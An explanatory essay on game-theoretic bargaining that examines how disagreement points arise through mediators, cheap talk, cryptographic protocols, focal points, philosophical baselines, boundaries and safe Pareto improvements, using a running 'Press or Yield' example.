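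This depends on the payoffs. In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin use a version of Chicken in which each player gets 4 if both back down and 0 if neither does. If only one backs down, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. (This Rabin is the cryptographer Tal Rabin, not the economist Matthew Rabin, who proved the theorem above.) There, the toss gives each player 3, while the mixed equilibrium gives only 2.5. Even in Press or Yield, the toss may be worth the small loss, because a shared expectation keeps the players from both pressing.

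The timing of the toss matters too. If the players agree to toss only after a breakdown, they enter the contract talks with equal fallbacks and settle on 7 each. If they toss before the talks, they settle on 9.5 for the winner and 4.5 for the loser. With a 10% risk of breakdown, each player expects 6.75 before the toss either way, but tossing before the talks gives the loser an obvious reason to ask for another toss.

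Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would often reach such a fair solution. They expect each person to argue for their own favourite instead. As with the random dictator, a player 1 who already expects (7,2) would refuse the toss.

### Why two players can't talk their way to the mediator's plan

A mediator could give each player a fallback of 5.25 by sending private recommendations. The two players can't do this through plain conversation. *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* (Vida and Forges, 2011) explains that both players know every message they exchange, so they can't imitate recommendations that each hears separately.

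After any conversation, each player must be making its best reply to what the other will do after that conversation, so the two are playing a Nash equilibrium. Different conversations can lead to different equilibria, as different outcomes of the coin toss do, but the overall result is always a mixture of Nash equilibria.

In Press or Yield, the payoffs from such mixtures form a triangle with corners at (7,2), (2,7) and (4.67, 4.67). No point in the triangle gives both players more than 4.67, so plain talk cannot make both better off than the symmetric fallback, which they could have reached without talking.

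| How the players produce the fallback | Fallback payoff for each | Expected payoff for each with a 10% chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (7,2) and (2,7) | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Mixed equilibrium without talk | 4.67 | 6.77 |
| Private recommendations | 5.25 | 6.825 |

The mediator's plan does better because it sometimes has both players yield without either knowing that the other will. If the players had openly drawn "both yield", each would know it could safely press. The plan therefore depends on keeping each player uncertain, which two people talking openly cannot do.

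### Replacing the mediator with more people

In *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, Bárány (1992) proves that four or more players can draw a joint plan at random without a mediator, so that each learns only its own part. They can therefore reach any correlated equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of a game in which they talk first.

Different players make different random choices and pass scrambled pieces of the information to one another, so nobody sees the whole plan. *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) describes one such protocol. After the initial random choices, two people send each message to its recipient, who can compare the copies and immediately detect a single liar.

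Laclau and colleagues strengthen Bárány's result for finite games with four players. In their version, players also respond rationally after discovering a deviation, given reasonable beliefs about who deviated. Each pair of players needs a private channel, everyone needs a way to make public announcements, and the plan's probabilities must be ratios of whole numbers. The method protects against only one deviator at a time, so two people who were supposed to check each other could agree to send the same false message.

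*Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk*, by Lepinski, Micali and colleagues, addresses collusion with protocols that provably give no coalition any additional power. The protocols rely on both computational assumptions and assumptions about the physical channels people use to communicate.

Bárány's method requires four people, which is a serious limitation for a two-party dispute. Dodis and colleagues point out that two players would need at least two helpers. The parties would be replacing one trusted mediator with two outsiders. This is an improvement in that neither helper alone would have to be trustworthy, but the parties would still have to find and agree on both.

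Forges (1990), in *Universal Mechanisms*, extends the idea to games in which players have private information. She constructs one scheme of conversation for every game with at least four players. Any payoff that a communication mechanism could achieve is a correlated equilibrium payoff of the game with this conversation added. The players may therefore still need a device that gives them correlated signals before they talk.

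Vida and Forges prove a similar result for two players, who may have to talk for a long time. The device receives no information about either player. But this privacy has no benefit in Press or Yield, where the players have no private information and the device could simply signal to each of them whether to press.

### Replacing the mediator with cryptography

The negative result for two players assumes they have unlimited computing power, so the recipient of a coded message can always break the code. Dodis and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that two players can reproduce the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium by talking before the game.

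The theorem assumes that both players are limited to calculations a computer can do in a reasonable time, and that secure two-party cryptographic protocols exist. The equilibrium is also approximate. A player might break the code by guessing the key, so Dodis and colleagues assume that players ignore negligible gains.

The players' task is to pick a random row from a list of pairs so that each learns only its own entry. For the 5.25 plan, the list has two rows of "yield, yield", one of "press, yield" and one of "yield, press". The main tool is a form of encryption that lets someone add a number to an encrypted message without being able to read it. The players can use it as follows:

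1. Player 1 shuffles the rows, encrypts every entry and sends the list to player 2.
2. Player 2 picks a row at random. It re-encrypts player 1's entry so that player 1 can't recognise the row, adds a secret number to its own entry, and sends both back.
3. Player 1 decrypts both entries. The first is its own recommendation. The second is unreadable because of the secret number, so player 1 passes it to player 2.
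4. Player 2 subtracts the secret number and reads its recommendation.

At each step, the players also prove to each other that they have followed the rules, using proofs that reveal nothing else.

Cryptography can expose cheating but can't force anyone to follow the protocol. Player 1 learns its recommendation first and might quit before step 4 if it doesn't like the result. Dodis and colleagues stress that a player caught cheating can still choose whatever action suits it best, so the other player needs a suitable response. In Press or Yield, the players can respond to player 1 quitting by switching to the equilibrium in which player 2 presses and player 1 yields. Player 1 would then get 2, less than the 4.67 it can expect when it is told to yield and obeys.

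Vida and Forges mention that the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath obtains a similar result by letting the players use urns or envelopes while they talk.

These methods replace the mediator's private messages but not the mediator's choice of plan, since the players could just as well use cryptography to carry out a plan that favours player 1. The players also gain little from the 5.25 plan. At a 10% risk of breakdown, it adds about 0.06 to each player's expected payoff compared with the mixed equilibrium, while the choice between (7,2) and (2,7) is worth 5.

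### Talking about private preferences

So far, both players have known all the payoffs. If they don't, they may prefer the same outcome without realising it, and talk can also help them discover this. Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, study two players who each choose left or right and get nothing if their choices differ. Each privately knows a number $u$ between 0 and 1. Coordinating on right is worth $u$ to that player, and coordinating on left is worth $1-u$. They exchange messages simultaneously before choosing.

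Babbling equilibria exist here too. Heller and Kuzmics look for renegotiation-proof equilibria, in which the players, after exchanging messages, never see another equilibrium that both would prefer. In these equilibria, the players always coordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one. Their messages reveal which outcome each prefers but not how strongly.

This can lower the players' combined payoff when they disagree. Suppose right is worth 0.9 to player 1 and 0.45 to player 2, while left is worth 0.1 and 0.55. Right gives a total of 1.35 and left only 0.65, but the players can't take this into account. If claiming a strong preference improved a player's chance of getting their way, everyone would claim one. Heller and Kuzmics note that other equilibria do reveal some information about intensity, but the players in them often fail to coordinate.

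Heller and Kuzmics cite the 1997 US auctions of radio spectrum as evidence that very limited communication can be enough. Bidders colluded by using the last digits of their bids to signal which regions they wanted. The model is less help with the fallbacks in Press or Yield, because both players already know that player 1 prefers (7,2) and player 2 prefers (2,7), so stating those preferences would tell them nothing new.

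### When the fallback payoffs are private

The parties may also know all the possible deals but not how well the other side would do without one. For example, a firm may not know how long a union could sustain a strike. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) studies this case, assuming everyone knows that some deal would be better for both sides than disagreement.

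Under certain conditions, if a procedure always reaches an efficient deal, a player's expected payoff cannot depend on its private fallback payoff. When fallbacks are known, by contrast, a better fallback generally brings a player a better deal.

The reason is clearest when the two fallback payoffs are independent. Suppose the parties have 14 units to divide, player 2's fallback is known to be 2, and player 1's is either 2 or 6. With full information, player 1 would settle for 7 or 9, respectively. If player 2 believed player 1's claim, a player 1 with a fallback of 2 would claim 6 and get 9 instead of 7. The lie carries no risk because the talks always succeed, so player 1 never receives its real fallback. Both types of player 1 would therefore make whichever claim brings the better deal, so both types must expect the same payoff.

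The result is less obvious when the payoffs are correlated. A player with a good fallback might then have different beliefs about the other side than a player with a poor one, and a procedure could try to use those beliefs to check the player's claim. Van Damme and Lang show that such a check fails if the Pareto frontier is a straight line and every combination of fallback payoffs is possible. Since the parties always divide the same total, they can treat their reports as moves in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each player has a value, the amount it can secure whatever the other does. Every type of player must expect exactly this value. No type can expect less, and if one expected more, the opponent would average less than its own value.

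The result depends on the shape of the frontier and on the players' information:

- If the fallback payoffs are independent, it holds for a frontier of any shape and for any number of players.
- If they are correlated and the frontier isn't straight, it holds for two players when every combination is possible and at least one of them has no more than two possible fallback payoffs. Van Damme and Lang give a counterexample in which both have three.
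- If some combinations are impossible, it can fail even with a straight frontier, because the procedure can threaten disagreement when the reports contradict each other. It can also fail with three players whose payoffs are correlated.

The theorem still holds when there is a mediator. Whatever the parties can achieve through a mediator or a long conversation, they can also achieve by reporting their fallback payoffs to a fixed rule that gives neither a reason to lie. This is a standard result called the revelation principle. Van Damme and Lang's proof covers every such rule, including those that keep the reports confidential. If a fixed deal, such as 7 units each, is better for both parties than any fallback they might have, they may as well agree to it and keep their fallback payoffs to themselves.

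Private fallbacks can affect the deal if the parties accept some breakdowns. In the example, suppose a claim of 6 still earns player 1 a settlement of 9, but the talks fail with probability $q$ whenever it makes that claim. A player 1 whose fallback is really 2 will tell the truth if

$$7 \ge 9(1-q) + 2q$$

so $q$ must be at least 2/7, or about 29%. A player 1 whose fallback really is 6 then expects about 8.1, which is more than the 7 it would get by claiming 2. The price is that more than a quarter of the talks with this type of player fail, although both sides know that a deal would be better.

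Van Damme and Lang doubt that parties would stick to such an arrangement, because they would want to renegotiate after a breakdown. If player 1 expects the talks to resume, it has much less to lose by exaggerating its fallback. The parties would therefore have to commit to walking away, which they cannot do by talk alone.

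## Theory: fallbacks that stand out without discussion

Talking does not settle whether the fallback in Press or Yield is (7,2) or (2,7), because each player has a favourite and neither can argue the other out of it. But they may not need to discuss it if something about their situation makes one fallback obvious to both. Each will then expect the other to follow it and will have a reason to do the same.

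### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a man who loses his wife in a department store when they haven't agreed on a place to meet. He can't just work out where she would like to go, because she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on. Schelling thinks they will probably meet anyway, because some place will seem the obvious choice to both of them. A focal point is an outcome that players expect each other to choose because it stands out in this way.

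It helps if only one outcome fits the description. The couple can't meet at the lost and found if the store has several. Schelling also gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, and asked where they would go to find a partner. The 11 people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones.

Focal points can work even when the players want different things. In another of Schelling's informal tests, one person got a sheet of paper with an X on it and another got a blank sheet. Each could add or erase an X without consulting the other. If exactly one sheet had an X at the end, its holder won $3 and the other person won $2. Otherwise both got nothing. Most people left their sheets alone, including 14 of the 19 with blank sheets, even though this meant accepting the smaller prize. Schelling's samples were small, and the experiments that Isoni,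 Sugden and Zheng review in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020) suggest that labels are a weaker guide when interests conflict.

Schelling argues that focal points also matter when people can talk. When a range of deals would leave both sides better off than failure, either side would concede more if it had to, so each needs a place where it can plausibly stop. A negotiator who drops from 60% to 50% can hold firm there because no other stopping place is as obvious, but one who drops to 49% looks likely to keep conceding.

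This reasoning fits a fallback even better than it fits a deal, because once talks break down, each party must act on its guess about the other. Isoni and colleagues recount Schelling's argument that any negotiation with a fixed deadline turns into bargaining without communication at the last moment. The fallback is what the parties do after that moment, but their guesses about it have already shaped their demands during the talks.

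Schelling's examples of limited war show adversaries observing a limit after diplomacy has failed. In the Second World War, the powers refrained from using gas, largely without negotiating the restriction. "No gas" was a rule each side could expect the other to recognise, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the 38th parallel and the narrow waist of the peninsula were plausible stopping lines because an army could halt at either without seeming to invite a further push.

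### Negotiating over a shortlist

A situation may rule out some fallbacks but still leave more than one. *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* models players who negotiate over only a focal set of Nash equilibria, and gives a solution for every set that might be focal. It also explores how such sets can make the outcome more efficient.

When the players could negotiate over every equilibrium, Rabin's guarantee in Press or Yield was only 2 each. Suppose the same guarantee applies when both players consider only a focal set of equilibria. If they consider only even-handed equilibria, the set contains just the mixed equilibrium, and each can count on 4.67. If they consider only equilibria without randomising, (7,2) and (2,7) remain and the guarantee is still 2. A shared focal set can therefore help a lot, but the model takes the set as given. A player 1 who expects (7,2) would object to a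 set that left it out.

### Symmetry and history in Press or Yield

Press or Yield is the same game for both players. If they know only the payoffs, any argument that player 1 should press applies equally to player 2, so only a symmetric fallback can stand out. Of the three equilibria, only the mixed one is symmetric, and it leads to a settlement of 7 each.

Now suppose that player 1 pressed and player 2 yielded after each of their last ten breakdowns. The payoffs are unchanged, but (7,2) is now the obvious fallback. If player 2 expects the pattern to continue, it will yield, and the settlement moves to 9.5 for player 1 and 4.5 for player 2. Isoni and colleagues distinguish between focal points that come from the payoffs and those that come from labels, such as who the players are or what they did before. Here the two kinds suggest different fallbacks.

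The philosopher Robert Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, uses an example from David Hume to explain why such patterns last. People rowing a boat together keep to the stroke they found by trial and error, even if it isn't the best or a fair one, because each expects the others to keep to it.

Player 2 could try to break the pattern by pressing after the next breakdown. This would lower its payoff by 2 if player 1 pressed as usual. If the attempt restored the symmetric fallback, player 2's expected payoff from each later negotiation would rise from 4.25 to 6.77, assuming a 10% risk of breakdown. But player 1 would lose almost as much per negotiation as player 2 gained, so player 1 has about as much reason to keep pressing until player 2 gives up.

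### Comparing the candidates

Real disputes usually have several possible focal points. A useful one should be unique, and each party should be able to identify it without help. It also shouldn't reward the parties for preparing threats before the talks.

| Candidate | Is it unique? | Can each side find it alone? | Does it reward preparing threats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Usually, but the parties may dispute the date | Yes, if both can observe it | It rewards changing the facts before the talks |
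| Existing possessions | Yes for land and goods, less so for noise or joint work | Yes, if both recognise who holds what | It rewards seizing things early |
| Doing without each other | In principle | Only by estimating how each would manage alone | No |
| Equal treatment | Only after the parties agree on what to equalise | In simple cases | No, if shares ignore what each could do to the other |
| Worst outcome | Only if both sides have the same one | Often | Yes, because a new harm makes it worse |
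| Nash equilibrium | In some games | Yes, if it is unique and easy to compute | Only for threats that a player would carry out |

The status quo and existing possessions do best on the first two tests. Schelling notes that negotiators are strongly drawn to the status quo ante (the situation before the dispute) and to natural boundaries, even when neither has much practical relevance. The weakness is timing, because after an invasion one side can call the present front line the status quo while the other means the old border. If negotiators routinely accept the present line, an army has a reason to advance before the talks start.

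Possession can serve as a fallback without a court to enforce it. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes pairs of islanders who meet over something both want. If one claims it and the other defers, the claimant gets 9 and the other 0. If both claim it, each loses 1, and if both defer, both get 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, each claims nine times in ten and expects a payoff of 0, because conflict and missed opportunities use up all the value. If both recognise one of them as the owner, the owner claims and the other defers, and neither gains by doing anything else. Recognised ownership also gives them a known fallback when they trade, and they can transfer it with a handshake.

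People may not have to reason their way to such a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which agents with evolved attachments to places or things avoid conflict by acting aggressively at home and giving way elsewhere. This would explain why ownership is so widely recognised, though it wouldn't show that the resulting distribution is fair.

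Equal treatment can be ambiguous. Press or Yield has several fallbacks that treat the players equally, but this matters little because they all lead to the same settlement. Business partners who want to treat each other equally, however, have to decide whether to equalise their hours, their pay or their gains from working together.

### Where should bargaining start?

Philosophers have argued over the same candidates while trying to say what a fair agreement would be. In a 1954 lecture, Richard Braithwaite considered two bachelors in adjoining flats, a pianist named Luke and a trumpeter named Matthew, who had to decide who would play on which evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these payoffs, with Luke's first:

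| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| **Luke is silent** | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| **Luke plays** | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

Braithwaite took the fallback to be Luke and Matthew playing at the same time. That is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew finds silence even worse. A breakdown therefore hurts Matthew less, which gives him a threat advantage. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

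The fallback strongly affects how the Nash solution divides the evenings between Luke and Matthew. Matthew plays on about 93% of them if the fallback is both men playing, but on only about 69% if it is silence. Choosing "the worst outcome" as the fallback doesn't settle which to use, because the two men have different worst outcomes.

Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains Braithwaite's method. It scores every combination of strategies by how far ahead it puts one player, solves the resulting zero-sum game, and then moves both players to the best outcome that preserves this relative advantage. The method needs a common unit for the players' utilities, which Braithwaite derived from the geometry of a parabola. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that the two bachelors in Braithwaite's example would be much influenced by geometry. An arbitrator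 could still use the method, but two neighbours would be unlikely to arrive at it separately.

John Rawls objected on moral grounds that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, Braithwaite's reasoning would let him drum whenever he liked. Rawls thought "to each according to his threat advantage" could not be a principle of fairness. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later version of the objection, in which Rawls also rejects shares that reflect political power, wealth or native endowments.

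The economist James Buchanan started from the opposite premise. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people, A and B, who share an island with no law. If they leave each other alone, A harvests 10 bananas and B harvests 12. But each is tempted to steal, so both put effort into raiding and guarding, and they settle at levels that neither can gain by changing alone. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution, and argues that it is the only basis from which people can negotiate.

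To compare the four views, suppose that the natural distribution leaves A with 8 bananas and B with 4. A could commit to burning part of B's crop, in which case A would lose 1 banana and B would lose 3. B has no comparable threat. Together they could produce 30 bananas and divide them as they liked. Leaving effort aside, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains.

| Starting point | Fallback for A and B | Settlement |
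|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite: threat advantage | 7, 1 | 18, 12 |
| Buchanan: natural distribution | 8, 4 | 17, 13 |
| Gauthier: no gain from worsening others | 10, 12 | 14, 16 |
| Rawls: no bargaining advantages | None | 15, 15 |

With bananas as the common unit, Braithwaite's method uses the burning because it gives A the largest lead over B. Nash's model gives the same threat point. Buchanan's fallback includes the raiding, which A would still want to carry out after a breakdown, but leaves out the burning, which A would not.

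Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, rejects both of these starting points and rules out bettering oneself by worsening someone else's situation. He derives this condition from John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that the test compares your situation with what you could expect if I were absent, and that failing to help you doesn't count as worsening it. So A need not share its harvest, but it can't count stolen bananas as part of its fallback. If land is plentiful and neither gets in the other's way, the fallback is (10,12).

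The absence test becomes harder to apply if land is scarce. Buchanan points out that two people on one island generally make harvesting harder for each other even if neither steals. If A would have gathered 12 bananas alone, it isn't obvious whether A's fallback should be 12 or 10. For Luke and Matthew, the test puts the fallback at (1,1), because without a neighbour each could play every evening and get his best payoff, 1. No agreement between them can match (1,1), so it can't serve as an ordinary disagreement point.

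On Rawls's view, neither A's skill at raiding nor B's skill at farming is a good reason for a larger share, so the view doesn't supply a fallback. His difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Since there are 30 bananas however A and B divide them, each gets 15. This answer is simple, but B would get more under Gauthier's rule and A would get more under Buchanan's.

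Buchanan allows that A and B might agree to stop raiding altogether. He thinks this agreement would stand out as a focal point because it is simple and well known. Both would gain by moving from (8,4) to (10,12). But if A could get 11 bananas by raiding, it would be worse off under a plain ban on raiding and would refuse. Buchanan accepts that the strong might then offer something like a slave contract, in which the weak work for them in return for slightly more than the weak could keep in a conflict. He presents this as an explanation of how rights could arise, and says he is trying to keep moral premises out of it as far as possible.

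A more practical objection is that Buchanan's starting point rewards preparing for conflict. Koons illustrates this with a game in which two people get 3 each if neither invests in predation and 2 each if both do. If only one does, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. Both therefore invest, and they get 2 each instead of 3. If the baseline excludes coercion, predation doesn't improve anyone's bargaining position, and both can stay at 3.

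Koons doesn't think this proves Gauthier right. A society could instead set the baseline at how people would do in a conflict if nobody had invested in weapons or defences and they had only their native abilities. This baseline would still favour the strong, but nobody could improve their position by arming. But it would be hard to use without discussion, because A and B would both have to guess the result of a fight that never took place.

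### Boundaries that protect the fallback

Gauthier's starting point gives B 16 bananas, but only if A would leave B's crop alone after a breakdown. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that a disagreement point is stable only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation. Someone who receives a low offer might go home, but an unacceptable threat might send them to the police, which changes what the other side gets if the talks fail.

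Critch proposes using boundaries to find such points. By a boundary he means something that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Many people can walk away from a negotiation because they have a home to return to, and because other people generally accept that they shouldn't attack them there or interfere with what they do. Critch suggests asking three questions in order:

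1. Is there already a physical boundary between the parties, and is it strong enough to hold?
2. If not, does a social convention protect one?
3. If there is no such convention, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew what position they would be in?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, each party can retreat behind its boundary and use its own resources. On the island, a ravine between the fields might be enough, or a custom that nobody touches another person's store. The third question is less helpful in a dispute, because A and B may disagree about what they would have agreed to. Critch presents the proposal as a research idea and doesn't derive a bargaining solution from it. Physical boundaries also don't always separate people's interests, since Luke and Matthew can both go home and still hear each other through the wall.

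In a comment on the proposal, Vladimir Nesov says that if one party can affect the other's payoff outside the negotiation, the two may end up bargaining over the fallback as well. He suggests a hierarchy of bargains. The parties first negotiate without crossing each other's boundaries. If that fails, the conflict escalates, and they may negotiate again from behind tighter, less comfortable boundaries. Each further failure leads to another level of the hierarchy.

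The island example shows how this could affect the settlement. Suppose A and B hope to produce 30 bananas together, but A will start raiding if they can't agree to keep the peace.

- At the lower level, they bargain over peace with (8,4) as the fallback. Peace gives them 22 bananas in total. Splitting the gain of 10 equally leaves A with 13 and B with 9, so B pays A three bananas not to raid.
- At the upper level, they bargain over working together with (13,9) as the fallback. They split the remaining gain of 8 and end up with 17 and 13.

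This is the same settlement they would have reached by using the natural distribution as the fallback from the start. The extra level makes a failure less harmful, because a breakdown at the upper level leaves them with 22 bananas instead of 12. But the extra level doesn't protect B's share if they split the gains equally at each level. If A could commit to burning the crop, adding another level below these would also lead to 18 and 12. B gets 16 only if there is a boundary that A can't or won't cross, which supports Critch's claim that the fallback needs protection.

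Critch also mentions the coco value, which doesn't need a constant disagreement point, but he objects that it depends on comparing different people's utilities. John Wentworth replied that the coco value needs only money or something like it, with stakes small enough that utility is roughly proportional to the amount. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that this condition fails in the games that matter most.

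### When the parties see different focal points

Even if a fallback has a clear boundary or a long history, the parties may notice different features. A can point to what happens when people raid, and B to the obvious line between its crop and A's. Koons treats the choice between two standards of fairness as a coordination game. If both people choose the first standard, they get 3 and 2, and if both choose the second, they get 2 and 3. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Agreeing on a standard therefore involves the same conflict as agreeing on a fallback in Press or Yield.

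Koons thinks precedent and simplicity can help people settle on one standard. Schelling argues that a disadvantaged player will often accept the obvious outcome because the other player expects them to. Both arguments are reasonable if only one outcome is obvious, but they don't help when each player sincerely finds a different outcome obvious.

Suppose player 1 relies on the history of Press or Yield, while player 2 relies on the symmetry of the payoffs. Player 1 demands 9.5 and player 2 demands 7, but they have only 14 to divide, so the talks fail. Player 1 then always presses, and player 2 presses one time in three. On average, player 1 gets 4.67 and player 2 gets 1.33. Both get less than under the (7,2) fallback that player 2 was trying to avoid.

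Some doubt would help the players. A player should press only if it thinks the chance that the other will press is below one in three. If each favours the equilibrium in which it presses but is less than two-thirds sure that the other sees the situation the same way, both should yield and get 6. If both are more than two-thirds sure, both press and get nothing. Two rival focal points that each seem clear to the player they favour are therefore more dangerous than unclear ones.

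The parties may also compete to make a particular feature stand out. Schelling observes that much of a negotiator's skill goes into shaping the situation before formal talks begin. A committee that meets to divide "taxes" may reach a different result from one that meets to divide "dues", and the figures under discussion can matter as much as the arguments. In one of his tests, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a $25 tax without talking to each other. Most chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split.

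Player 2 could use the same tactic against an unfavourable history. It might bring up other disputes in which player 1 yielded, or argue that conditions had changed, until the equal payoffs were the only clear guide left. If this worked on both players, player 2's settlement would rise from 4.5 to 7. If it worked only on player 2, the players' demands would again be incompatible.

Player 1 might prefer not to discuss the fallback. In a version of Schelling's map problem, two parachutists had to meet, but only one knew where the other had landed. Almost everyone in the informed role walked the whole way, while most people in the other role stayed put and benefited from not knowing. A player with a favourable precedent is in a similar position to the uninformed parachutist, because discussion could only give the other player a chance to propose something else.

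## Theory: conditional commitments that make breakdown less costly

If two players each expect the other to yield, both will press after a breakdown and get nothing. They may never agree on who should have yielded, but both would replace (0,0) with something better, as long as the replacement applied only when both were about to press and changed nothing else.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement. It changes how the parties play a game so that each does at least as well as in the original game, however that game would have gone. The parties can use one without agreeing on a fair division, or even on how likely each outcome is.

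### Giving delegates a different game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia refrains, army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
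|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland refrains, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland demands, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Both commissions will therefore raise armies, which leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner. One of these is a war in which each country loses 3. The governments trust their commissions to bargain well but can't predict what they will do.

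The governments can improve on this by changing the commissions' instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, but if both demand the desert, each government penalises its commission as if there had been a war with a payoff of −3. The commissions now face the same four pairs of numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have fought a war, they now both demand the desert without armies, which is actually worth 1 to each country. In the other three cases, the countries get what they would have got under the original instructions.

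Suppose the commissions play the symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands the desert one time in four. War then breaks out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The governments don't need this estimate to accept the instructions, because the instructions never make either country worse off.

The argument assumes two things about the commissions. First, they never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't affect their play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and units of payoff. The second assumption is doubtful if labels matter, and Oesterheld and Conitzer mention focal points as a possible objection. If Aliceland has a record of standing firm in armed confrontations, Bobbesia might give way to its army but not to an unarmed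 delegation. Aliceland could then lose by agreeing to the new instructions.

Each government also has to make its instructions depend on the other's. Otherwise Aliceland could send an army against an unarmed Bobbesia and get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each side submits a contract or computer program that can read the other's. The program might instruct the commission to play the new game if the other side's program matches, and to demand the desert with an army if it doesn't. They prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium of such a game, as long as default play gives each player at least its minmax value.

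Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal it, so robot 2 guards it, which slows both of them down. Robot 1's owner can forbid it to steal and tell it to choose between projects as if stealing and guarding were still going on. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. Both owners do better, whichever projects the robots would have chosen.

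Requiring safety rules out some changes that would raise the players' total payoff. In Press or Yield, replacing (7,2) with (6,6) would raise the total from 9 to 12, but it isn't safe because player 1 would lose 1. Two players who thought (7,2) and (2,7) equally likely would both prefer (6,6) on average, but a safe improvement can't replace either outcome with it.

### Simulated conflict and surrogate goals

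The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group working to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, has a research programme on these improvements. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives simulated conflict as a key example. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni suggests single combat as an imperfect historical precedent.

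Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 10. A would win a war with probability 60%, and each side would lose 3 from the fighting itself. On average, war is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and a simulation is worth 6 to A and 4 to B. If the parties split the gains from agreement equally, A gets 6 and B gets 4 with either fallback, so neither side has a reason to object to the simulation.

The case is harder if war would cost A only 1 and B 5. The fallback is then (5,−1), and A's lower cost of war gives it a settlement of 8. A simulation removes these costs, and so removes A's advantage.

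| | Settlement for A and B | Expected payoffs with a 10% chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Real war | 8, 2 | 7.7, 1.7 |
| Simulated war, same bargaining as before | 8, 2 | 7.8, 2.2 |
| Simulated war, bargaining from the new fallback | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |

Both sides gain if they keep bargaining as before. But B now gets 2 by agreeing and 4 by refusing, so it is tempted to refuse. A will accept the simulation only if B can commit to conceding as readily as it would have under threat of a real war. DiGiovanni describes the general idea as making conflict less harmful while bargaining as if it were just as harmful as before.

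A surrogate goal is a way to redirect threats. Suppose an extortionist threatens to burn down a company's warehouse. The company could put an agent in charge who cares as much about a worthless pile of scrap wood as about the warehouse. If the agent is very slightly more willing to pay to protect the scrap, the extortionist will threaten the scrap instead, and carrying out that threat would cost the company almost nothing. If the agent is much more willing to pay, the company loses more in ransom. The extortionist will go back to threatening the warehouse if the agent is less willing to pay for the scrap.

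### Why capable parties may lock in incompatible demands

Two parties may clash even if they can make binding promises and read each other's promises. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Each takes some time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has too.

Each party could instead promise to back down if the demands turn out to be incompatible. But the other party would then have a reason to demand more, knowing that it would get its way. A party that expects this may prefer to make an unconditional demand, despite the risk of conflict.

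*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that bargaining can break down even when the players' programs can read each other's code. In its example, two players have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both players get nothing.

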